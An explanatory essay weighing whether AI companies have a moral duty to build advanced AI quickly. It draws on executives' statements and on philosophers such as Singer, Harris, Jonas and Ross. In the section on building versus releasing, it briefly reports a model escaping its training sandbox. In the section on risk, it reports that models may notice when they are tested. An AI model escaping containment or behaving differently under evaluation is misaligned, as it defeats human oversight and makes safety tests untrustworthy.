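# The moral duty to build beneficial AI and the case for building it fast

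## What do AI developers say they are morally bound to do?

In April 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that he has "moral obligations" to work towards prosperity for everyone, to empower all people and to advance science and technology. The heads of several other artificial intelligence (AI) companies hold something close to this view, though they seldom put it so directly. They present building advanced AI as something they owe to others, because it could cure diseases, speed up research and give anyone with a phone expert help. Some people in and around the industry go further and argue that AI should arrive quickly, since people die every day of illnesses that better technology might cure. Critics answer that the same technology could cause a catastrophe, and that its makers have not asked the people who would suffer from it. The two sides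 disagree about facts, such as how much good AI will do and how soon, and about the ethical questions of what able people owe to strangers and what risks they may impose on them without asking.

The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) reports that Altman published his statement hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his San Francisco home, and that in the same post he called fear of AI "justified" because society is going through perhaps its largest change ever. The passage on obligations, which TheWrap quoted in *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, lists three ends, and building AI is not one of them. Altman then describes AI as the most powerful tool for expanding human capability that anyone has seen, and says that the world "deserves huge amounts of AI". His argument from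 the duty to the technology therefore depends on a factual claim about means. He also writes that these are obligations "for me", which leaves open whether anyone else has the same duty and whether having it permits him to put other people at risk.

### What the companies build

OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. A model is a computer program that gets most of its abilities from training, in which the developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the program does well on enormous quantities of text and other data. Because engineers do not write these abilities in by hand, they often find out what a model can do only by testing it.

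The developers aim to build AI much more capable than present systems. OpenAI uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Anthropic prefers the term "Powerful AI". In its share prospectus, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, the company says such a system could outdo top human experts in almost every intellectual field, control laboratory equipment and robots, and run for weeks with little or no human involvement.

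Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Failed alignment or malicious use of a capable system could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the narrower risk of an outcome that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Developers themselves warn of these risks. Anthropic, for example, told prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as the Hindustan Times reported in *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

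Developing a model and releasing it are separate acts. When training ends, only the developer's own staff can use the model. The developer may test it for months, use it for research, give a few outside partners access, sell access through an app, or publish the weights so that anyone can run a copy. In 2026, Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos models because of the danger of hacking and at first gave access only to people who defend computer systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that this had probably lost the company a large part of a lead of several months, according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*. OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

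The distinction between building a model and releasing it matters because benefits and dangers appear at different points. Patients gain nothing from an unreleased model unless the company's own scientists use it to find a drug. But even before release, thieves could steal the weights, and a model can escape during training or testing. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that OpenAI paused training in September 2026 after one of its models broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off the internet. Other dangers are discovered only once the public has the model. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training and that these may go unnoticed until after release. A developer could therefore accept a duty to build AI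 and still hold back a particular model for a long time.

### Access and prosperity

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its purposes about two weeks after Altman's post. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, names five:

- Democratization: OpenAI will resist the concentration of AI's power in a few hands, and wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions, so that AI laboratories do not settle them alone.
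- Empowerment: it will give users wide latitude to pursue their own aims, while starting cautiously where the harm is uncertain and relaxing limits as evidence comes in.
- Universal prosperity: it will drive down the cost of AI so that everyone can share in the wealth. Altman offers this as the reason why OpenAI buys so much computing power while its revenue is relatively small.
- Resilience: it will work with governments, other companies and society at large against new dangers, such as models that make it easier to create a pathogen.
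- Adaptability: it will change its positions as it learns, and be open about when, how and why.

Altman admits that empowerment and resilience can conflict. He can imagine periods in which OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and he expects others in which it must solve serious safety problems together with governments and rival developers before going further. He does not say how to recognise such a period or who would declare one. If the duty to empower people gives way when the danger grows, it is one weighty reason among several, and someone has to compare it with the others before deciding how fast to build.

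Much of OpenAI's case rests on the contrast between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people at large hold it. Altman makes a similar argument in his April post, which The Decoder reported in *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. He compares the effect on people of the prospect of controlling AGI to that of Tolkien's ring of power. The only remedy he can think of is to share the technology so broadly that nobody has the ring, while making sure that the democratic system stays in control. If he is right, wide access protects people as well as enriching them. But because the argument is about who ends up with the technology, it would be just as sound if everyone got access in 2035 as in 2027, provided that no company had entrenched itself in the meantime.

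OpenAI sometimes states broader aims, which in *Built for broad benefit* include faster science and economic growth, an automated AI researcher, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. In a September 2025 post, *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman suggested that "maybe" access to AI will eventually count as a fundamental human right. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has made his own case for personal access in a public letter. A right normally puts a duty on somebody, but a right to use existing AI tools is different from a duty to invent stronger ones.

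By the end of 2026, OpenAI was describing the duty to build AI as conditional. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, give human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold of capability, and they argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

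### Cures, and a duty to warn

Amodei's case starts from medicine and the death of his father in 2006. A few years later, researchers found a treatment that raised the recovery rate for his father's disease from 50 to 95 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure*. Amodei told the story again on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, and said that the disease became curable "two years later", as Mint reported in *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives*. He also said that sufficiently powerful AI working with people could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade, and that he hoped fewer families would miss a cure by just a few years, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure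 on AI safety*. He made a similar forecast in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace".

The story illustrates how lives and welfare are lost when a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have. One man might have lived if the treatment had come three or four years sooner. The story shows less about AI, because the delay was in medical research, and how far better AI would shorten such delays also depends on laboratories, patients and regulators. Amodei acknowledged some of these limits in the same remarks, saying that there are only early results so far and that experiments and clinical trials will still take time, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*. He also promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as it needs to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control.

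His 2026 essays have the same two sides. "The Adolescence of Technology" appeared on 26 January, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In the essay, Amodei asks the reader to suppose that a "country of geniuses" appears around 2027, with perhaps 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman. The image helps explain why he both hopes for so much from AI and fears it, since such a country could do a century's worth of biology, but any government would regard its sudden appearance as a threat to national security. In January he nevertheless thought it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian states would carry on. By September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", he was calling for a slower pace.

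Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) makes the most specific proposals. He wants American law to treat the most capable models somewhat as it treats aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. He wants to ease regulation in biomedicine, where he expects AI to bring its biggest humanitarian benefits. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he proposes that agencies prepare now to accept computer predictions of toxicity and dosage in place of some slower experiments, once the predictions work.

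The two proposals are compatible. A person can want cures to arrive sooner and also want frontier models to face more obstacles, because the speed of AI development is only one of the things that determine when a patient gets a drug. In the June essay, Amodei writes that he has a duty as an AI leader to be open about the risks, but he does not use the word "duty" for building AI. In the 2025 interview that The Decoder summarised, he said he feels obliged to warn people because he thinks the benefits are so large.

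### Science first, or speed first

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, bases his case on what AI can do for science. He has long described his plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. His best evidence is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. He received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within about a decade.

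AlphaFold is a good example of AI doing what its makers promised. It is also a specialised tool, so biologists could benefit from it without anyone releasing a general system that can write software or converse about pathogens. Hassabis made a similar distinction when he told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that, if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold. His argument strongly supports building AI for science, but it is a much weaker reason to race to build general models or to sell them early. Justifying that would take evidence that general models do more for science than specialised ones could in the same time.

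Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist, claims that speed itself is a duty. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, he wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths are a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was kept from existing. Asking only for a delay is indeed a poor defence for deliberately keeping a technology from people it would save. But Andreessen's argument is one-sided, because he counts the deaths that a slower pace would cause and leaves out any that it would prevent. Amodei also dwells on the people whom late cures fail to save, but he has no patience with some of the "accelerationists" who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In his 2025 interview, he said that these people lack a humanistic sense of the technology's benefits and run on adrenaline.

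### The argument in five premises

None of these people sets out the full case for speed step by step. Put together from what they say, it runs as follows.

1. People who can do very great good ought to do it.
2. Advanced AI will do very great good.
3. It is better for that good to come sooner.
4. The companies now at the frontier should be the ones to build it.
5. The added risk is acceptable, and these companies may accept it.

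Therefore these companies ought to build advanced AI, and build it fast.

Without the claim that sooner is better, the remaining four premises support only the first half of the conclusion, that the companies ought to build advanced AI at some point. A developer that finishes in seven years meets that demand as fully as one that finishes in five. Only the third premise supports building it fast, and that premise is ambiguous. It may mean that, other things being equal, a benefit is better early than late. Hardly anyone would deny this, but other things are not equal if the faster schedule leaves less time to test models, secure the weights and work on alignment. Or it may mean that an earlier date is better all things considered, including the extra risk. This second reading does yield the conclusion, but it is not obviously true, and someone has to weigh the harm of delay against the dangers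 of haste to establish it. Andreessen asserts the second reading. Amodei rejects it. In the September essay, as The Straits Times quoted it, he wrote that not building the technology deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless.

Speed can also fail to help if drug regulators can't keep up. If AI doubles the number of promising drugs but agencies can review only as many as before, the extra drugs wait in a queue, and a year saved in drug discovery may get treatments to patients only a few weeks sooner. Amodei himself expects AI to overwhelm the approval system unless governments reform it.

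The claim that AI will do great good can be false even if everything else in the argument is true. In his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Altman writes that people can now imagine a world that cures all diseases, which falls short of predicting one. *Our principles* is more guarded and says that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". Anthropic has made "the benefit of humanity" its formal Company Purpose, but the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that the company's prospectus says it cannot assure investors of achieving this. Lawyers put such disclaimers into every prospectus, so one shouldn't read much into the wording. A deeper doubt is whether giving people more power makes them better off. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, a reply to an earlier OpenAI statement, objects that a wonderful future is more fragile than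 a general increase in everybody's power, much as giving a child everything it wants is a bad way to raise it. On this view, AI could do exactly what its users ask and still leave the world no better.

The usual argument for having the present companies build advanced AI is replaceability, the idea that if one developer holds back, another will do the same work anyway. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said on a podcast that year that if OpenAI does not move quickly, someone else will, and that the people most mindful of AI's social consequences could then lose control of it. A company making this argument needs to show both that others would build AI regardless and that they would do it worse. The first claim alone shows only that the company's contribution makes little difference. The second is each developer's judgment of itself, which others may not share. Amodei, for example, says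 he left OpenAI because he had lost trust in the sincerity of its leaders. Someone could also agree that advanced AI is worth having soon but prefer that a public laboratory or an international project build it. Asked on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman to make decisions about AI, Amodei answered that nobody had, and said he was deeply uneasy that a few companies and a few people were making them, according to HotNews' *Șeful unei companii de top din Silicon Valley*.

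That exchange also bears on risk, because the fifth premise makes claims about both how large the danger is and who may accept it. Even the developers find the size of the danger hard to establish. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its models may notice when it is testing them, which limits what the tests can prove. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who had just left the company said in September 2026 that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Such a belief does not by itself make the work wrong, since a surgeon may also believe that an operation could kill. But the surgeon's patient has consented, while most of the people whom a failure of advanced AI would harm have had no say in decisions about it. *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026)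 covers an interview in which Altman talked about the trade-offs that humans should accept for the sake of AI, which involve risks to a great many people besides himself. So even if a risk is small enough to be worth taking, the companies might not have the right to take it.

The remaining premise is the moral one, that people who can do very great good ought to do it. If it is false and the other four premises are true, building advanced AI would be admirable but optional, as endowing a hospital is for a rich person. A developer could stop for the sake of safety, or for no particular reason, without wronging the people who would have benefited, and Andreessen's accusation would apply at most to those who prevent others from building. Altman plainly thinks that his own work is more than optional. Whether he is right, and whether a duty to bring about prosperity and knowledge could require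 building AI in particular, depends on what people owe others beyond not harming them.

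## Is there a duty to advance science and benefit people?

Most people accept that they ought to help others sometimes. Philosophers call this the duty of beneficence, and they disagree about how much it demands and whether it is as strict as the duty not to harm. A person who says she must build AI because it may cure diseases must assume a fairly demanding version of this duty, since the people she hopes to help are strangers, the cures do not exist yet, and the attempt may hurt someone.

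The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known argument for a demanding duty in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He was writing about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. His argument has three steps.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
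3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering by giving up things that matter far less, such as new clothes they do not need.

It follows that they ought to give, and that not giving is wrong. Singer supports the second step with an example. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer then argues that it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away, or whether other people who could help are doing nothing.

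Singer gives a strong and a moderate version of his principle. Under the strong version, which he thinks is correct, people should keep giving until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. Under the moderate version, they don't have to give up anything morally significant. Critics usually object that the strong version is too demanding, but this objection has little force for the founder of an AI company, who enjoys the work and may grow rich from it. A founder has more reason to worry that some duller use of his money and talent would save more people, because under Singer's principle he should then do that instead.

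### From a pond to a laboratory

The principle allows for research. In a later postscript, Singer says that developing agriculture is usually a better long-term investment than handing out food, and that aid should take whatever form is most effective. But he also says that people have no obligation to give aid unless it is likely to work. The rescuer at the pond knows that the child is in danger and what to do about it, and sees at once whether he has succeeded. An AI developer knows that people are dying of cancer, but she has to guess whether and when a larger model will save them.

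A guess can still be worth acting on if enough is at stake. A one-in-ten chance of saving 10,000 people is worth more, on average, than the certain rescue of 100. But anyone who reasons like this has to count small chances of disaster in the same way, and can't accept a ten percent chance of a cure as a reason to build AI while dismissing a one percent chance of a catastrophe as speculation. They also have to compare AI with everything else the money could buy, because Singer's principle doesn't favor a technology for being advanced. Singer complained in 1971 that Britain had given the refugees £14.75 million and had already spent more than £275 million developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

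Singer also limits the principle by what he means by "sacrificing" something comparable, which is causing something comparably bad to happen, doing something wrong in itself, or failing to promote a comparable good. So the principle does not entitle anyone to endanger others for the sake of a good aim. A developer who relies on it must first show that building AI quickly will not do comparable harm, which is much of what the critics dispute.

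The principle also supports some of the developers' aims better than others. Singer argues for a duty to prevent very bad things, and he allows that one might think it good, but not obligatory, to make other people as happy as possible. The duty clearly covers curing a childhood cancer, but it may not cover making comfortable people richer or giving everyone the "personal AGI" that OpenAI has promised.

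### Harris and Brassington on research

John Harris, a bioethicist at the University of Manchester, argued directly for a duty to do science. Harris (2005), in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, claims that people ought to undertake, support and even take part in serious research, above all in medicine. He gives two grounds:

- Rescue: when someone could probably prevent serious harm at a reasonable cost and does not, that person becomes responsible for the harm. Relieving disease often requires research, so people ought to further it.
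- Fairness: nearly everyone has benefited from vaccines, antibiotics and clean water. Someone who accepts these benefits and contributes nothing to the practice that produces them is a free rider.

Harris mostly has in mind modest contributions from ordinary people, such as giving a blood sample or letting a hospital keep tissue after an operation. He compares them to jury service, which is compulsory because the courts could not work without it. The duty applies only if the research is well designed, has a reasonable prospect of producing knowledge that will benefit people, and has expected benefits that justify the burdens. Even then, other moral considerations can override it. An AI project could meet these conditions, but calling it science would not be enough to show that it does.

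Iain Brassington, also at Manchester, rejects both grounds in *Bioscience and the Good Life* (2013). He uses "rescue" to mean saving people from a present danger. Closing a swimming pool or teaching children to swim prevents drownings but rescues nobody, and he thinks research is more like the swimming lessons. He adds that even if research did count as rescue, nobody would have to choose it. Brassington defines a duty as something a person can be blamed for leaving undone. If each person owed the world five units of rescue, someone who used all five to feed the hungry could not be blamed for leaving research undone. Research is also a gamble, and unlike pulling a child from a pond, it has no clear point at which someone has done enough.

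Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, had already answered an earlier version of these objections. They write that someone who passes a drowning child on the way to take part in a medical study should save the child, but should go back to the study the next day. If a child is likely to drown tomorrow in an unfenced pool, the pool's owner ought to put up a fence today. They add that £5 given to research is less likely to save a life than £5 given to Oxfam, but successful research may save far more lives. Brassington, in a second reply, *Defending the duty to research?* (2010), grants that Harris's position had become slightly stronger but still finds it insufficient.

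Chan and Harris are right about timing. A death that research could prevent in ten years is as real as one a doctor could prevent tonight, provided the research works. But they don't refute Brassington's point about alternatives. They say people should do both when they can, yet nobody can support every good cause, and a person who puts everything into malaria nets has not wronged the people AI might have cured.

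Part of the dispute over fairness concerns two imaginary housemates, Jack and Meg. Meg minds dirt more than Jack does, so she always cleans the kitchen and he enjoys the result. Brassington says Jack does not wrong her, because she would have cleaned it anyway. Chan and Harris answer that, by that logic, Jack could stop paying rent whenever Meg would cover his share to avoid eviction. Brassington also points out that people already pay for research through taxes and insurance. Chan and Harris reply that someone who pays 50p for a £10 ride still has not paid his fair share, and that money does not always get a study the volunteers it needs.

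If the fairness argument works at all, it applies with some force to AI developers, who build on decades of other people's research and train their models on other people's writing. It gives them a reason to contribute something in return, which they could do by paying tax, publishing what they learn about safety, or giving hospitals free use of their existing models. The argument does not require them to build a more powerful model or to deliver one by a particular date, and they would be wrong to contribute in a way that endangers the people whose work they used.

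*Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty* defends Harris's conclusion with a different argument, based on a hypothetical agreement. Health care depends on continuous research and nobody knows what care they will need, so taking part in research can be seen as part of a contract among people who all need medicine to advance. This is a sensible way to think about clinical trials. Applied to AI, the contract would also have to address the risk of harm, because the people making it would not know whether an early release would save them as patients or harm them as bystanders. They would want to know the odds before agreeing to any particular speed.

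### Jonas on progress and disaster

The philosopher Hans Jonas disagreed that society owes anyone progress. In his 1969 essay "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects", he called progress an optional goal and said there is nothing sacred about its pace. He wrote that a slower conquest of disease is terrible for those who die waiting but does not threaten society. To avert a disaster, society may demand sacrifices that it may not demand for the sake of improvement. He therefore held that people have no duty to volunteer for medical experiments except in widespread medical emergencies. Fethe (1993) defends this claim in *Beyond voluntary consent*.

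Harris and Jonas disagree about whether ordinary deaths are an emergency. Chan and Harris write that someone who loses his life loses everything, and it is hard to see why it should matter to him that his disease is common. Jonas considers society as a whole, which has always lived with disease and can continue to do so. One can agree with Chan and Harris about how much each person loses by dying and still think that Jonas has an important point. A society that cures a disease ten years late loses many people in the meantime, but it survives to cure others, which a society that collapses cannot do.

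Jonas later built an ethics around this difference. In his 1972 lecture *Technology and Responsibility*, he argued that modern technology raises questions earlier ethical systems never had to face, because people can now change the world far more than they can foresee the results. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he drew from this the strict rule that no one may ever gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith*). He also advised listening to predictions of doom more than to predictions of bliss. On this view, a company that believed its next model had a real chance of ending humanity could not go ahead, however many cures the model might produce.

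Taken literally, the rule forbids too much, because almost any large undertaking adds some tiny chance of catastrophe. It also offers no guidance when holding back is dangerous too. If only advanced AI could stop an engineered pandemic, building it would be a way of averting disaster, and Jonas's distinction would support building it. So developers can use his argument to defend AI as protection against some greater danger, but not as a faster route to ordinary medical progress.

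### Harming people and failing to help them

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave a less drastic reason for caution in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He denied that any single principle, such as "produce the most good", settles every moral question. He held that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for wrongs, helping others and not injuring them. He called these prima facie duties because each one decides what a person ought to do unless a weightier one conflicts with it. In the chapter *What Makes Right Actions Right*, he gives the example of someone who breaks a promise to relieve another person's distress. That may be right, he says, because relieving distress was the weightier duty in the circumstances. But if keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do equal amounts of good, Ross would keep the promise without hesitation.

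Ross thought the duty not to injure others (non-maleficence) was stricter than the duty to help them (beneficence), according to the lecture notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*. People do not generally think it right to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one to give alms to another. But Ross did not think harm was always forbidden, and he wrote that he could find "no general rules" for comparing how strict such duties are (quoted in New World Encyclopedia's *W.D. Ross*). A developer who follows Ross should therefore give extra weight to the injuries her system might cause, but he does not say how much.

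Ross's ranking is close to a distinction that many philosophers draw between doing harm and allowing it. Brassington illustrates it with a visit to Victoria Falls, where the custodians had put no railing on the cliff path. This did not ensure that anyone would fall. Someone who jumped out of the bushes to startle a visitor at the edge would have done something much worse. Similarly, refusing a beggar money may be wrong, but it is not a mild form of stealing from him. If this distinction holds, Andreessen goes too far when he describes deaths that faster AI would have prevented as a form of murder. A developer who holds back her own system allows those deaths, while someone who stops another person from supplying a cure comes closer to causing them. This makes a ban harder to justify than a voluntary delay.

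Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, reply that the patient dies either way. Chan and Harris likewise say that failing to prevent harm is as morally reprehensible as doing it directly. In 1975, the American philosopher James Rachels offered a famous pair of cases. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another man comes to do the same to his cousin, but finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. This shows that letting someone die can be as bad as killing, at least when rescue is easy and the motive is vile, but not that the difference never matters. Most people think that a surgeon may leave one patient untreated to save five others, but may not cut up a healthy visitor for organs that would save the same five.

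Consequentialists reply that patients would soon avoid hospitals where surgeons did such things. They also reasonably object that a ranking without numbers can fit almost any verdict after the fact. But even if they are right about all of this, it doesn't follow that AI should be built fast. Someone who is fully responsible for the deaths her delay allows is just as responsible for the deaths her haste causes. Dropping the distinction between causing and allowing deaths removes an extra reason for caution, but the two sets of deaths still have to be compared.

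### A medical system, now or in a year

An invented case shows how much these differences matter. A developer has finished an AI system that diagnoses hospital patients. If she releases it now, over the next year it will save 1,000 people who would otherwise die, but its mistakes will kill 100 who would otherwise live. If she waits a year, further tests will remove the fatal mistakes, but nobody will benefit in the meantime. After that year, the results will be the same either way.

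Suppose releasing an AI system would prevent 1,000 deaths and cause 100. A consequentialist would release it, because 900 fewer people would die. On Ross's view, the decision depends on how much more weight harming carries than helping. Someone who gives harm five times the weight would count the 100 deaths as 500 and release the system, while someone who gives it twenty times the weight would count them as 2,000 and wait. The answer changes at ten times, and Ross offers no method for deciding whether the right weight is above or below that.

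Under the moderate version of Singer's principle, the developer has no duty to release the system, since 100 deaths are plainly a morally significant sacrifice. The strong version requires release if the smaller loss is not comparable to the larger one and if releasing a system with known fatal faults is not wrong in itself. Singer leaves both judgments to his readers. Jonas's absolute rule doesn't apply, because the system threatens only the lives of individual patients. He would see a stronger case for release during an epidemic than in an ordinary year.

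Brassington's main objection to Harris also loses force here. He notes that once an effective drug exists, helping to supply it is no longer research and is comparable to giving grain. The duty to supply an existing treatment is therefore much stronger than the duty to search for one. The case for building AI quickly usually concerns treatments that nobody has found yet.

Who the 100 victims are matters a great deal. Suppose that 100,000 patients will use the system and nobody can tell in advance whom it will misdiagnose. Each patient then has a 1 percent chance of being saved by it and a 0.1 percent chance of being killed by it. A well-informed patient could sensibly accept those odds, much as people accept risky surgery. Ross's worry is weaker in this case, because the developer is not sacrificing one group for another.

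Now suppose that the victims are not patients. Criminals use a general model to attack the computers that run a city's water supply. The people who die gained nothing from the model and agreed to nothing, so the duty not to harm them applies in full, even though the criminals bear most of the blame. Frontier models are more like this case than the first, because a model that can help a doctor write software can also help an attacker write it. Counting the lives saved cannot settle whether anyone may accept such a risk on other people's behalf, because that is a question about consent.

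The developer may have other choices. She could give the system only to hospitals where a doctor checks every diagnosis, which might save most of the 1,000 and kill few of the 100. If she has such an option, both Singer and Ross would tell her to consider it carefully before choosing between the other two.

### Who owes it, and how soon?

Singer thinks that a bystander's duty shrinks when others are helping, since less remains to be done, but not when they are doing nothing. Chan and Harris argue that what matters in a rescue is that somebody saves the swimmer, so one person's rescue can count for everyone. They don't want everyone on the beach "jostling and getting in each others' way". If the duty is to see that patients get cures, then one laboratory can fulfil it on behalf of several, and rival companies can't each claim to be morally bound to find the cures first. Each can still argue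 that the others would do it worse, which is the claim about replaceability.

Harris argues that individuals, companies and societies all have a duty to support research. A founder's duty is personal, and he could meet it by funding vaccine research without ever training a model. A company can commit itself more firmly, as Anthropic has by writing the benefit of humanity into its formal purpose, but it also has obligations to its investors and staff. Much of the duty Chan and Harris describe is collective, and people fulfil it through taxes and public institutions. A state seems the natural body to carry it out, because it can weigh AI against hospitals and schools and, in a democracy, has to answer to taxpayers. Harris's argument therefore supports public research at least as well as it supports any private AI company.

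A person's duty to help depends partly on their abilities. Singer's principle applies only to what is in a person's power, and Chan and Harris excuse a bystander who can't swim from going into the sea, though he may have to help in some other way. Engineers who could do what almost no one else can therefore have a stronger reason to do it. But this doesn't permit them to put others at risk without their consent, just as a strong swimmer who ought to attempt a rescue may not take unwilling passengers into the surf with him. Developers' expertise also makes them better placed than anyone else to notice what could go wrong, so it strengthens their duty to prevent harm as well as their duty to help.

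Philosophers since Immanuel Kant have distinguished perfect duties, which require or forbid definite acts, from imperfect duties, which set an aim and leave people some choice about how to pursue it. Keeping a promise is a perfect duty, and helping those in need is normally an imperfect one. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, another reply to Harris, accepts that research is an important social good but argues that rescue and fairness yield only an imperfect duty. On this view, people may choose when, where and how to help, and research has no special status among their options. Altman's statement of his own obligations fits an imperfect duty well, since it specifies only aims.

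An imperfect duty can still require speed. The passer-by at the pond can't say that he prefers to help someone else next week. People have less freedom to choose whom to help, and when, if someone is in grave danger, help is sure to work, and nobody else can give it. Distributing a tested medicine that is sitting in a warehouse comes close to meeting these conditions. Building a general AI system that does not exist yet is far from meeting them, because no one knows whether it would work, and scientists can attack the same diseases with specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Promises also limit this freedom. A company that has promised a hospital a diagnostic system by March has a duty to deliver it by then, just as it has a duty to test its models before release if it has promised to do so.

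This freedom also does not permit endless delay. A developer that withheld a working cure for years out of indifference would have failed in the duty, whatever other good it did, but delaying to find out whether the product kills people would not be the same failure. A company would have to build AI soon, rather than merely have good reason to build it, only if there were good evidence that AI would save many people whom other methods would not save in time, and that the danger to everyone else was small. The first condition depends on facts about medicine and laboratories.

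## How much can AI speed up science and medicine?

The boldest detailed forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He thinks this could include reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness, and a lifespan of about 150 years. He admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to make this list and that its details will almost certainly be wrong. The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists and can run as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

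Several drug company executives said in November 2026 that they expect a much smaller speedup than Amodei does. They already use AI throughout their research, and they disagree with him mainly about how long it takes to find out what a drug does inside a human body.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei starts from the economic idea of marginal returns, which is how much more you get by adding a little of one input while the others stay the same. An air force short of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter would help with a given task. He also asks what would hold the work back once intelligence was plentiful, and lists five limits.

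- The speed of the physical world: cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
- Data: particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity: some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
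- Human constraints: laws, the rules for clinical trials, people's habits and the behavior of governments all slow things down.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and computation uses some minimum of energy.

Because of these limits, he rejects the idea that a superintelligent system would transform the world in days. But he expects most of the limits to loosen over time, since a clever enough system could look for ways around them, such as inventing a test in a dish to replace one on live animals.

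His number comes from his view that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing and the mRNA technology behind some COVID vaccines. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would give 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He stops short of a hundred times as often because experiments need several rounds, and each round takes time that more thinking can't eliminate. But many discoveries don't depend on each other, so millions of AI researchers could pursue them at the same time.

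He gives three reasons for thinking that biology is short of talent. The same people often make several of the big discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have been made years earlier. And successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, so money can't be the main constraint.

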